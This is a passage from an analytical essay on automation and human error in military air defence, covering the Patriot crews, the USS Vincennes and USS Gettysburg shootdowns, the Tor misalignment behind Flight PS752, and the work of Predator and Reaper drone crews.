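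Army personnel policy made matters worse by routinely reassigning operators before they reached a journeyman's level, which research cited by Hawley suggests takes several years of full-time work. After an operational test of Patriot around 2010, the Pentagon's director of testing, J. Michael Gilmore, wrote that the system needed a level of operator expertise that "exceeds the current Army training standard".

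In 2017 Hawley reported that incidents of the kind seen in Iraq still occurred during operational tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events did not go as planned and operators faced situations they had not trained for. He gives no counts, so it is impossible to say whether the errors had become rarer since 2003, and crews naturally make more mistakes in a test that surprises them than on a quiet shift. But fourteen years later, with new software and a new safety control, crews were still making errors that the Army knew to look for. Hawley's explanation is that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its controls allow the crew to do.

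## Aegis cruisers: USS Vincennes in 1988 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

The US Navy's counterpart to Patriot is Aegis, the combat system on its cruisers and destroyers. Crews of two Aegis cruisers have shot down the wrong aircraft. In July 1988 USS Vincennes destroyed Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz with 290 people on board, and in December 2024 USS Gettysburg fired on two US Navy jets over the Red Sea and hit one. Both times a captain decided to fire. The Patriot crews of 2003 acted on a wrong label from their computer, but on the cruisers people made the wrong identification themselves. Vincennes's computer had the airliner's correct altitude and speed throughout, and Gettysburg's screens showed the jets only as unknown contacts.

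### What Aegis automates and what the crew sets in advance

Aegis connects a ship's radar, computers, displays and missiles. The radar follows many objects at long range. The computers open a numbered track for each one, update its position, speed and altitude, and automatically send the track to other ships. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described these strengths when he endorsed the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). He added that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. People had to make that judgement, and Vincennes's radar operators could not even tell a large aircraft from a small one.

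The crew make the judgement in the ship's combat information centre. The captain and senior officers watch large shared screens, while sailors at consoles call up the details of individual tracks, run the IFF equipment and report what they find over internal voice circuits.

Crews can make some decisions before any aircraft appears. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, explains in *Army of None* (2018) that they do this with "doctrine statements", which are rules for handling tracks that meet certain conditions, such as a given speed, altitude or heading. A rule may leave every step to the crew or work much like Patriot's semi-automatic or automatic mode. The captain can keep a person in the loop for most contacts and still have an instant response ready for a missile flying just above the water.

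Settings can also be layered. On the day of the 1988 shootdown, one of Vincennes's short-range defensive guns was in automatic mode but under a "hold fire" order, so it would not shoot. Other rules apply to the crew instead of the computer. An operator labelled Flight 655 "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the Iranian coast. He was following an instruction that is blacked out in the published report, so someone had decided in advance to initially treat unidentified aircraft from that direction as suspect.

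### Seven minutes on USS Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July 1988, Vincennes and a frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery, were fighting Iranian gunboats. Flight 655 took off for Dubai 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas airport, which served both civilian and military aircraft. The cruiser's radar detected the plane at 47 nautical miles, and the first missile hit it seven minutes and eight seconds later.

Captain Will Rogers and his crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and there had been intelligence warnings of trouble over the 4 July weekend. During a gun battle in April, Iranian fighters had taken off from the same airfield. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked another American warship, USS Stark. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, listed the thought of Stark among the pressures on Rogers.

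Fogarty had an unusually good record to work from. The ship's data tapes showed the position, speed, altitude and IFF replies of every track second by second, along with most of the buttons console operators pressed. The tapes contradicted much of what the crew remembered.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | What the tapes recorded | What crew members reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
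| 34 | Climbing through 6,160 feet at 334 knots, with a civilian-style IFF reply | An F-14, because of a military IFF reply |
| 20 | About 10,000 feet at 360 knots, still climbing | Several operators remembered the altitude starting to fall |
| 12 | 12,370 feet at 380 knots, still climbing | Further reports of falling altitude as the aircraft came closer |
| 10, at launch | 12,950 feet at 385 knots | 7,800 feet and descending at 445 knots, in the ship's later report |

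The crew's first mistake was identifying the aircraft as a possible F-14. Civilian and military aircraft both answer IFF queries in what the Navy calls Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s were using Mode II code 1100. The sailor in charge of identification read that code on a separate IFF display and announced a possible F-14.

He had pointed the display at Bandar Abbas by setting its "range gate", the distance from which it accepts replies. Aegis updated the airliner's track automatically, but the range gate stayed where it was until he moved it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that morning were carrying signals unusually far, so the display may have picked up a military aircraft on the runway while he believed he was querying the one in the air. Crowe thought this possible and General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought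 it plausible, though nobody could trace the signal. Aegis automated only half of the job, so an operator who watched the computer update a track could easily forget that he had to update the IFF display himself.

Another operator then labeled the track "F-14" on the large screens. Those screens combined the computer's data with text the crew typed in, so a sailor's inference now appeared beside an accurate radar position. Crist thought that entering the label turned it into an authoritative identification. One officer jumped up and called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the warning, but nobody else in the room disputed the label.

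Crowe doubted that the label changed the outcome. He argued that without it, the aircraft would have stayed "assumed hostile" and the crew would have treated it much the same. It was flying straight at them from a military airfield and did not answer their warnings. Fogarty found that the Navy's standard warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for, so the lack of an answer was weaker evidence than it seemed.

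Recent experience could also easily mislead a crew into thinking that a contact worth challenging was almost never an airliner. In the month before, American ships in the Gulf had challenged aircraft 150 times, and 125 of those challenges went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Crews mostly challenged aircraft that already looked suspicious, so the figures were a poor guide to overall air traffic. Airlines had scheduled ten flights out of Bandar Abbas that day alone. The identification supervisor checked the timetable when the track appeared, but Flight 655 was running too late to match it.

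### Why the crew reported a descent

The crew needed to know whether the aircraft was climbing or diving, because an airliner leaving an airport climbs and an attacker may dive. The large screens could not show altitude. Operators had to read it as a number on a small display at their own consoles and compare it with an earlier reading to see a trend. Crowe recommended adding a simple indicator for "ascending" or "descending".

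Most reports of falling altitude came from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who helped maintain the air picture. He worried that the officers were so absorbed in the gunboats that they were forgetting the aircraft, and he used every gap on the voice circuit to remind them. By the end he was reportedly shouting. A jammed gun had forced the ship into hard turns at 30 knots, which threw books and loose equipment to the floor. The circuit was so busy that people struggled to pass information.

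The coordinator's own display would have shown the altitude rising. Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the discrepancy, and they suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is certain of what is happening misperceives or rejects data that do not fit. The coordinator had no doubt that an F-14 was attacking, and an attacking F-14 might well dive. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because the specialists arrived after the formal hearing had closed and because it would fit almost any mistake that matches what a frightened person expects.

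A more mechanical explanation is that the computer reassigned the airliner's track number. Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474, while the frigate USS Sides tracked it as 4131. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Aegis identified the two tracks as the same aircraft, kept the number 4131, and gave 4474 to a distant US Navy jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet. A Naval Postgraduate School study, *The Vincennes Incident*, examines how far this reassignment could account for the shootdown.

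Fogarty's timeline gives it some support. About two minutes before launch, an operator called up 4474 for five seconds and would have seen an aircraft at 11,900 feet, flying at 448 knots, 110 miles from the ship. The airliner never went much above 385 knots, so the 445 knots in the ship's later report looks far more like the jet's speed. Several operators also placed the start of the descent at 20 to 25 miles, roughly the airliner's distance when the operator called up 4474.

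The swap explains the coordinator's reports less well. He remembered noticing the change of number while the aircraft was still more than 30 miles away. The distances he was calling out, 11, 10 and 9 miles, matched the airliner's and were far from the jet's. According to Fogarty's timeline, the number 4474 had dropped out of the system by the time the coordinator began reporting falling altitude. The tapes could not establish what the officers saw, because they did not record actions at the consoles of Rogers and his two closest advisers.

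Probably both things happened. The swap may have introduced a wrong speed and the first false report of a descent, which a crew expecting an attack then repeated without checking again. Neither Crist nor Crowe offered the change of numbers as an explanation, although it is a clear example of a new failure mode. Aegis correctly merged tracks from two ships, as its designers intended, but it reused a track number within minutes, so people asked about one aircraft and were told about another.

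The officer who advised Rogers on the air threat could have caught the error. Crist pointed out that a glance at the display in front of him would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. The officer testified that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Rogers in turn relied on him, and left the displays to operators who he thought could read them better than he could. He also ran the ship by "command by negation", which lets subordinates carry on unless the commander objects. Crowe defended this reliance on the grounds that nobody can double-check every figure in a battle. But when several people repeated the same claim, it sounded like independent confirmation. Three other sailors supported the coordinator's belief, and Crowe could not tell whether they had reached it on their own.

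It is also uncertain how much the false reports of a descent mattered. Crist thought the last report "may have been pivotal", but Crowe doubted that one piece of information would have settled the matter. Rogers had already held fire once, when the aircraft was 20 miles away, because it was emitting none of the radar signals he would expect from a fighter. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and his decision to shoot.

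Fogarty concluded that if Rogers had relied on the Aegis data alone, he might not have fired. Vincennes is therefore an awkward example of too much trust in machines, because the crew would have had a better picture if they had trusted the data more and their colleagues less. Some over-trust in Aegis did occur that morning on another ship, Sides, which did not have the system. Its captain had correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner, and some of his crew were shouting that it was a commercial flight. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he kept his assessment to himself because he assumed that Vincennes, with its better radar, had a better picture than he did.

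### The night of 21–22 December 2024

Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman's strike group. That night the group launched its first attack on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The Houthis answered with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew had expected. The group shot down two of each, a US official said in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. Commanders switched some of the strike aircraft to defending the ships. Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that the switch surprised him, and he had called his superiors to raise his concern.

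The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) describes several problems that then coincided. The defending aircraft received orders to return to the carrier just as a new shift was taking over in Gettysburg's combat information centre. The cruiser had to reduce its radar coverage to land a helicopter. Its IFF equipment was malfunctioning, as was the radar on the E-2D Hawkeye, the early-warning aircraft overhead. Observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft were already back on board. When two F/A-18 Super Hornets appeared as unknown contacts, the team took them for more cruise missiles.

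Marine Corps Times reports that Gettysburg launched the two missiles at 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time. The first jet was a tanker on its approach to land. Its two crew members saw the missile leave the cruiser and thought it was chasing a drone until it turned towards them. They ejected moments before it struck. The second jet had refuelled from the first shortly before. Its pilot lit the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet before falling into the sea. Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

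People elsewhere in the group realised quite quickly that something was wrong. At 11:25 the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly tracks where there should have been a missile, and then a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." The group's battle watch captain, who was supervising operations for the admiral, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Investigators thought the admiral should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, but that was a lot to expect with only about a minute between the launches. The battle watch captain's delay is harder to excuse, because the cruiser was still tracking friendly aircraft as targets.

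### What Gettysburg's watch did not know

The Navy released its 152-page investigation in December 2025 and blacked out the names of those it held responsible. The report describes faults in most of the equipment used to tell friends from enemies. The fullest quotations from it are in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

Link 16, the radio network over which American ships and aircraft share their positions and tracks, had been "noticeably degraded" for weeks, and it had failed for about three hours earlier that evening. Investigators also listed a problem with the Link 16 messages in which friendly aircraft report their position and identity. The IFF system had several intermittent faults. It sometimes displayed out-of-date replies, did not show replies in the military's Mode 5, or failed to match replies to the tracks in the Cooperative Engagement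 Capability (CEC).

CEC is a network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft into one picture. The published findings list CEC, IFF and Link 16 among the deficient systems. Business Insider reports that the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the cruiser's main interoperability system early in the deployment. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, reports in *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)* that Navy testers had recently tried out the network on a new class of destroyer and an aircraft carrier, but did no operational test of it on Aegis ships in the same period.

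Many of Gettysburg's sailors knew that the IFF system was unreliable, and several told investigators that it failed often. But those on duty when the cruiser fired did not know that it was failing at that moment, which The Washington Times (2025) attributes to the change of shift. Investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there are four friendly jets in the area for every incoming missile, so the odds that a new contact is a missile are 1 to 4. A missile never answers IFF. Suppose that a working system shows replies from 95% of friendly jets, and a faulty one from only 20%. These figures are invented for the example. If a contact shows no reply:

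- with a working system, the odds of a missile are (1 × 1) to (4 × 0.05), or 5 to 1, which is a probability of 83%
- with a faulty system, they are (1 × 1) to (4 × 0.80), or 1 to 3.2, which is a probability of 24%

The screen looks the same in both cases. A watch team that believes the equipment is working will treat silence as strong evidence of a missile, but if the equipment is faulty, silence is hardly evidence of anything. This is a kind of automation bias, but it does not require blind trust in the computer. The team could reason soundly and still reach the wrong conclusion if nobody had told it about the fault.

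Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG deployment* reports that investigators faulted people up and down the chain of command for trusting the ship's information too much and missing warning signs. They concluded that sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shots. The Navy described a failure of "forceful backup", the duty to speak up and step in when a colleague is about to make a mistake. Press accounts omit most of the evidence that should have prompted sailors to intervene, so outsiders would find it difficult to judge how obvious the error was at the time.

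The crew had also had little practice with the group it was protecting. The Navy had planned a ten-day group exercise before the deployment, but a shortage of refuelling ships cut it to two days. Gettysburg operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. The ship in charge of air defence took no part in planning that night's strike, and members of its watch did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. Knowing the return plan would have given the crew a way to recognise the jets without IFF.

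American Homefront Project (2025) notes that Gettysburg was the first ship to come out of a controversial, years-long modernisation programme. But Navy officials told reporters that they had found the same IFF problem across the fleet, and had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting deficiencies in Aegis. They also started 15 training initiatives.

### Two captains, two standards

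Hodges's missiles killed nobody, but investigators found that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". In 1988 Fogarty had found that Rogers acted prudently, even though Rogers's missiles killed 290 civilians.

Some of the difference comes from the standard each investigation used. Fogarty judged Rogers by the information the captain had used, the time he had, and his belief that his ships were in danger. The later investigators judged Hodges's decision against everything available to him. Rogers would probably have fared worse by that standard, because a nearby display showed the correct altitude. Under Fogarty's standard, much would have depended on what Hodges's team was telling him, and the team believed it was looking at missiles. Rogers was also fighting gunboats at the time, and Crowe could put the main responsibility on Iran, while in 2024 there was nobody outside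 the Navy to blame.

The harsher standard is useful because it leads investigators to ask why good information did not reach the person who needed it, but it can be unfair if they then blame only him. Investigators acknowledged that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained Hodges, and that his team could not help him regain situational awareness. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the total risk building up in the strike group. Hodges gave up his command in January 2025, but according to The Washington Times he had completed a standard two-year tour, so his departure is poor evidence that he was punished. The Navy has declined to publish what action it took against anyone.

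### Did the Navy handle automation better than the Army?

Scharre thinks the Navy's Aegis community has managed automation better than the Army's Patriot community did. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), makes a similar comparison between the two services to illustrate how an organisation's habits affect its operators' reliance on machines. If they are right, two forces can get quite different results from similar technology, and the Army's troubles in 2003 were more avoidable than they look.

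The record somewhat supports their view. American Homefront Project called the Gettysburg shootdown the first friendly-fire incident in decades. The Navy had sent more than 30 warships into sustained combat in and around the Red Sea, where the Houthis had tried to attack its forces more than 200 times. Two mistaken engagements against that background compare well with Patriot's two in eleven, but the comparison is loose because the Red Sea figure counts attempted Houthi attacks rather than Navy engagements.

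Aegis crews also seem to have been more careful than the Patriot units to keep decisions to fire in human hands. Doctrine statements let a captain decide in advance which threats should get an automatic response. Nothing in the published findings suggests that either cruiser fired because someone forgot which mode the system was in, as happened with the order to ready the launchers near Karbala. The Vincennes crew erred by trusting the system too little rather than by trusting it without question.

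Gettysburg weakens the part of the claim about what crews know about their machines. The case closely resembles Patriot's. In both services, IFF had been failing for some time and people in the organisation knew this, but the crew that fired did not. Both services also sent a unit into combat before it had practised enough with the aircraft around it. Much of the case for the Navy was that nothing like Vincennes had happened again, which is no longer true, though one shootdown in 36 years does not show that Aegis crews err often.

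It may be a mistake to treat either community as uniform. The practices Scharre admires have to be maintained through joint exercises, proper handovers between shifts, and someone who insists on knowing which equipment is broken. A ship with the same consoles and doctrine as the rest of the fleet can lose those practices in a few months of rushed operations. The Navy's advantage over Patriot, so far as it had one, seems to come more from practice than from design.

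Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts (2021) are more pessimistic about air defence systems as a class. *Meaning-less Human Control* catalogues 28 of them and argues that automation has left operators with roles that are minimal but impossibly complex. It sets three conditions for real control: operators must understand how the system works and where it is weak, understand the situation, and be able to question the machine's output. Gettysburg's watch team did not meet the first two, so it had little chance of meeting the third. Vincennes fits this account less well, because its crew had plenty to do and good data, and erred mainly by relying on what they told one another.

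Crews can also attack their own side without a system like Aegis. In March 2026 the United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait, reportedly to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot, and on 4 December 2026 another American aircraft hit a US F-16. Investigators have not had time to explain the F-16 case, and neither incident can yet support a conclusion about causes. Fighter pilots also use automation, including radar and guided missiles. But if the reports from Kuwait are right, one pilot made the same kind of mistake three times as the team in a cruiser's combat information centre.

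## The Tor missile unit that shot down Flight PS752 in 2020

An Iranian missile crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 near Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. According to Iranian investigators, the crew had set up their vehicle with true north wrong by 105 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from Tehran's international airport seemed to be flying in from the direction of Iraq. Unlike the crew of USS Vincennes, whose radar showed them where the airliner was, the Iranian crew probably did not have the aircraft's correct position. They made the set-up error before they had a target to assess or had to decide whether to fire.

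Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board, part of the country's civil aviation authority, published its final report in March 2021. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) followed three months later, and it summarizes the Iranian account and disputes much of it. The Canadian team had classified intelligence but no access to the missile crew or the vehicle's recorders, so the evidence for the misalignment comes mainly from Iran. The team thought the misalignment was likely and found it consistent with the weapon's specifications.

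### How one wrong heading moves every track

The Tor-M1, which NATO calls the SA-15, is a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radars and missiles and can hit aircraft 12 to 16 kilometres away. It has a crew of three or four, including a commander, a system operator and a driver. Attackers usually target air defences first, so crews have good reason to keep moving.

The Tor's radar measures an aircraft's direction relative to the vehicle, so the computer needs the vehicle's heading to convert that into a compass bearing. An inertial navigation system supplies the heading by sensing each turn from a known starting direction. Crews normally power the vehicle down before moving it by trailer. The system can then lose its orientation, so the operator has to realign it with north on start-up. Experts told the Canadian team that an operator who did not follow the procedure could conceivably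 introduce an error of 105 degrees.

Suppose the vehicle faces 40 degrees, roughly north-east, but the computer has its heading as 145 degrees. The radar detects an airliner 90 degrees clockwise from the front of the vehicle.

- true bearing: 40 + 90 = 130 degrees, or south-east
- displayed bearing: 145 + 90 = 235 degrees, or south-west

The computer adds the same 105 degrees to everything else it shows:

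| Object | True bearing | Displayed bearing |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner leaving the airport | 130° (south-east) | 235° (south-west) |
| Second aircraft, 20° further round | 150° | 255° |
| Missile arriving from the west | 270° | 15° (just east of north) |

The error also rotates each aircraft's apparent direction of travel. An airliner flying north-west, at 315 degrees, appears to fly at 60 degrees, a plausible course for a missile crossing from Iraq towards Tehran.

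The operator would probably see nothing odd on the display, because rotating the whole picture leaves distances, speeds and altitudes unchanged, and two aircraft 20 degrees apart stay 20 degrees apart. To find the error, the crew would need to compare the display with the known direction of something outside the vehicle.

The error would not make the missile less accurate, because the Tor steers it by commands from its own radar, which measures both the missile and the target from the same false north. But the operator would lose a good way to identify the target.

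Operators may also watch an assigned sector, marked by lines on the screen. A sector that appeared to cover the approach from Iraq would actually have pointed towards the airport. The experts thought this might have made the operator focus on targets there and overlook other signs that one of them was an airliner.

### The night of 7–8 January

Iran had just attacked American forces in Iraq and expected them to strike back. The times below come mostly from Iranian officials, and the Canadian team disputes the entries for 04:54 and 06:07.

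| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 00:00 | The Tor arrives at Bidkaneh, west of Tehran. |
| About 02:00 | Iran fires some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq. |
| 04:54 | The crew move the Tor 100 metres, which introduces the misalignment, and put it on standby. |
| 06:07 | The crew switch the Tor from standby to operation. |
| 06:12 | PS752 takes off. |
| 06:13:56 | The operator classifies it as a threat. |
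| 06:14:19 | He tries to report the target to a coordination centre, which records no message. |
| 06:14:39 | He fires the first missile. |
| 06:14:56 | The missile detonates near the aircraft. |
| 06:15:09 | He fires the second missile. |
| 06:18:23 | The aircraft crashes. |

The operator fired 43 seconds after classifying the aircraft and 20 seconds after trying to report it. Iranian procedure required him to get approval before firing, so he should have held fire when he heard nothing from the coordination centre. He launched the second missile 13 seconds after the first detonated, apparently because he saw that the target was still flying. Experts believed he could have stopped guiding a missile at any point before it reached the aircraft.

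Accounts of the size of the error differ by two degrees, which does not affect the explanation. DW reported in July 2020 that Iran's preliminary factual report put it at 107 degrees. The Iranian report also described a chain of four failures, and The National's *Iran says misaligned radar led to Ukrainian jet downing* quotes its conclusion: "If each had not arisen the aircraft would not have been targeted."

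The misalignment explains the operator's suspicion better than his certainty. It should not have affected the aircraft's displayed speed or altitude, and PS752 was climbing normally. But the main screen of such a system typically shows an unidentified object only as an icon, and the precision of this Tor's altitude display is unknown. The operator also had reason to expect a missile. Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said that the air defence network had warned units several times of incoming cruise missiles and that the operator had ten seconds to decide.

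### The dispute over the official account

The Canadian team accepted that the operator probably mistook the airliner for a hostile target, and found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack. It objected to explaining the shootdown only by the operator's actions.

The team doubted the story of the 100-metre move because the Tor would probably have driven that distance under its own power, and such systems do not usually need recalibrating afterwards. It also doubted that a crew on the highest alert had left their weapon on standby for over an hour. It thought the crew might have misaligned the Tor when they first set it up, six hours before the shootdown.

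The timing matters because nine airliners left the airport before PS752 that night, four of them after 04:54. If the radar had been on and misaligned, they too would have seemed to come from the south-west, and the operator's superiors would have had several chances to notice. By Iran's account, the last of these airliners took off 28 minutes before the crew switched the Tor to operation, so PS752 may have been the first departing airliner the crew saw.

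If the Canadian version is right, it is unclear why the crew held fire on the earlier flights. The Government of Canada infers that the operator consulted his superiors about them, as Iranian procedure required, but presents no record of this. The vehicle's recorders might settle the question, but Iran had not shared them.

The criticism of Iran's commanders is stronger where it relies on facts that Iran reported. The military had cleared PS752 to start its engines 17 minutes before take-off, and a civil-military coordination centre had the flight's details and civil radar data. Iran has not shown that anyone passed this information to the Tor crew. Military clearance was the only precaution that applied to flights leaving Tehran, and it could do little to protect them if the crew did not know which flights had been cleared.

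Hajizadeh suggested that jamming or an overloaded network had cut the operator off. The Canadian team found no evidence of jamming and thought overload more likely, but pointed out that an outage should have affected other missile units too. Planners can prepare for an overloaded network, especially when they have just put every unit on alert.

Iran had also left the airspace over Tehran open. Its military had rated the risk of misidentification as "high" on four air routes near the Iraqi border, and controllers cleared those routes of traffic at about 05:15. The military rated the risk as "low" for departures from Tehran and gave airlines no warning. The US aviation regulator had barred American carriers from Iranian airspace at 03:40, citing the danger of misidentification, but Ukraine was not on its distribution list. Iran's investigators nevertheless faulted the Ukrainian airline for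 not following events on social media.

After the shootdown, the Iranian military reran its risk assessment with the actual chain of errors included and again concluded that PS752 had been safe to fly, which is very hard to accept. Planners could have anticipated a misaligned unit, although Iran's investigators called the crew's errors "unanticipated". Iran reportedly had 29 Tor systems in 2018. If each moved once a night for 30 nights, and crews misaligned the system in one of every 1,000 set-ups (an invented rate), the chance of at least one misaligned unit would be 58%.

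Iran's board treated the military's conduct as outside its remit, and Canada's Transportation Safety Board objected. Iranian prosecutors indicted ten people without disclosing who they were or what they had done. The Canadian team had unconfirmed information that the operator may have trained others on the Tor. If so, inexperience would not explain the error.

Ukraine distrusted the Iranian account from early on. In July 2020 an unnamed senior Ukrainian official called it "not particularly credible" because Iran had changed its story so often, according to SBS News' *Iran says 'human error' to blame for downing of Ukrainian passenger plane*. Iran had spent three days denying that a missile hit the aircraft. That is a good reason to want the recorders, but not evidence of a different cause. Canada wasn't neutral either, since it had lost 55 citizens and was preparing to seek reparations.

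The Iranian and Canadian explanations could both be right. The airliner might have survived if the crew had aligned the Tor correctly, as Iran argues, or if commanders had closed the airspace or checked the crew's information, as Canada argues. An investigation limited to the crew's actions will miss the remedies that were available to commanders.

International proceedings have not resolved the dispute over the shootdown. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took Iran to the International Court of Justice in 2023. They claim Iran failed to take all practicable measures to prevent the shootdown and failed to investigate it properly, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *ICJ Asked to Open Case Against Iran over Downing of Flight*. In 2024 they brought a second case to the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. The council rejected Iran's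 objections to its jurisdiction in March 2025, and Iran appealed to the court.

PS752 Justice's *The Case Timeline*, a chronology from the victims' families, shows that both cases were still held up over jurisdiction in March 2026, when the four states filed their answer to the appeal. The rulings so far therefore do not address why the crew fired. Also in March 2026, the ICAO Council adopted rules on conflicts of interest in accident investigations. The rules, which take effect in November 2028, address a weakness of the Iranian inquiry, in which a state agency investigated a shootdown by the state's own forces.

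### Checks that could have exposed the error

Checking the display against a single aircraft in a known position would have revealed the misalignment. In the example above, civil radar puts the airliner at 130 degrees and the Tor's display puts it at 235. Subtracting the 105-degree error from every track corrects the whole display. A crew could make this comparison by radio after each move, and there were plenty of aircraft to check against that night. It would probably take a few minutes and require a working link and someone at headquarters with time to answer. The best time would have been soon after midnight, before Iran's own attack made the network busy.

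A mandatory alignment test would work without the network. The software could block operation mode until the crew had checked the vehicle's heading against an independent reference, such as a landmark's known bearing. Even a hand compass accurate only to within 10 degrees would reveal an error of 105 degrees, if read well away from the vehicle's steel. The equipment would be cheap and the test short, but a lock that stops a crew from firing could get them killed if an attack came just after a move. A safer design might let the crew override the lock, while the display marked every bearing as unverified and headquarters received an alert. Crews in a hurry would presumably use the override often.

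Some of the other precautions the Government of Canada discusses would have helped less with this error. For example, some countries with older missile systems mark civil air lanes on the radar display by hand and verify them with headquarters. On a misaligned display, lanes drawn at their correct bearings would be in the wrong place relative to the traffic, so an airliner flying in its lane would appear well outside it and look more suspicious. The markings would help only if the crew noticed that the lanes were empty, or if headquarters compared the lanes with actual flights.

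If the operator had identified the aircraft directly, the error in its apparent direction would not have mattered. PS752's transponder was working, but Russian identification friend-or-foe equipment may query on a different radio band from the one airliners answer, and the Canadian team could not establish whether this Tor had such equipment. Compatible equipment would add hardware and maintenance to every vehicle. The Tor is also known to carry a television camera, which might have shown the airliner's flashing lights in the dark, although lights near the horizon could have interfered. Using the camera would have taken some of the operator's 43 seconds, and he had already spent 20 of them waiting for a reply.

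Airlines and passengers would have borne the expense of closing the airspace, not the Tor crew. Secrecy was no reason to keep it open after 02:00, when the missiles were already on their way to Iraq. Iran also knew the danger to airliners from 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. But closing the airspace would have left the Tor misaligned, and armed forces have their own reason to test alignment. If an American missile had come from the west that morning, the display would have shown it coming from just east of north, perhaps outside the sector the operator was watching.

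## Crews of the Predator and Reaper drones

The MQ-1 Predator and its larger successor, the MQ-9 Reaper, are American drones that can watch an area for many hours and fire missiles at targets in it. An autopilot does much of the flying, and the pilot sits in a control station that may be on another continent. People often call such aircraft "unmanned", which makes them a good test of the beliefs that automation reduces the number of people needed and lowers error.

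### How the crew's work grew

Timothy Cullen, an Air Force fighter pilot who later co-wrote the 2016 article, studied Reaper crews for his MIT doctoral thesis, *The MQ-9 Reaper remotely piloted aircraft* (Cullen, 2011). In 2009 and 2010 he interviewed 50 pilots, 26 sensor operators, 13 mission intelligence coordinators and 8 imagery analysts, and watched training missions at Holloman Air Force Base. Censors blacked out parts of the thesis, but the geographer Derek Gregory retells much of its history of the crews' work in his Geographical Imaginations essay *Predatory networks*.

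Over Bosnia in the 1990s, a Predator pilot mainly programmed the autopilot to fly from target to target and monitored the flight path. Two sensor operators found and tracked the targets with the cameras. A planning cell in a tent outside received lists of 50 to 300 targets and talked to the crew by telephone or through the tent flaps. The crew had very little discretion, and Cullen calls the Predator of this period "a passive source of data".

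That changed over the next decade. From 2003, a small team near the war zone handled take-off and landing by direct radio link, and a crew in the United States flew the rest of the mission by satellite. A mission intelligence coordinator took over the work done in the tent and sat inside the control station with the pilot and a sensor operator. The crew talked by voice and in secure chat rooms with commanders, military lawyers, image analysts and troops on the ground. They combined information from these people, helped to assess threats and contributed to commanders' decisions. Once the Predator carried missiles, they also had to carry out strikes, watch the results and adjust.

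In Cullen's history, the crews and their commanders sought much of this work themselves, partly because gathering pictures for others had low status. They used a capable machine to attempt something more ambitious, which resembles the law of stretched systems more than Bainbridge's leftover tasks. A crew that can warn a patrol about an ambush is doing more than one that photographs a list of sites, so it would be unfair to count all the added work as a drawback of automation. But a misunderstanding in a chat room can now contribute to a strike, which could hardly have happened when the crew only took pictures.

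Cullen found that trust in automation, along with experience, skill and social interactions, shaped how crews worked. Crews wanted to deal with the people and tools around them "in a form they could anticipate, understand, and evaluate". They can ask an analyst to explain a doubtful identification, but they cannot question a control station that freezes without explanation, so they have to learn from experience which faults matter.

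Elish (2018), in *24/7*, draws on 14 months of fieldwork between 2010 and 2015 with Air Force officers, contractors and others involved in drone operations. She describes a cold, dark room in which the pilot and sensor operator face at least six screens, some running what looks like old office software. One pilot called it the "worst designed system in history", though former fighter pilots may be hard to please. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RPA Cockpit, Mental Overhaul*, Mica Endsley, then leaving her post as the Air Force's chief scientist, says the Air Force rushed the control stations into service without human factors engineering, and that operators had to "hunt" for information. Her criticism suggests that, in an emergency, a crew will overlook something that is on the screen.

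### How many people one patrol takes

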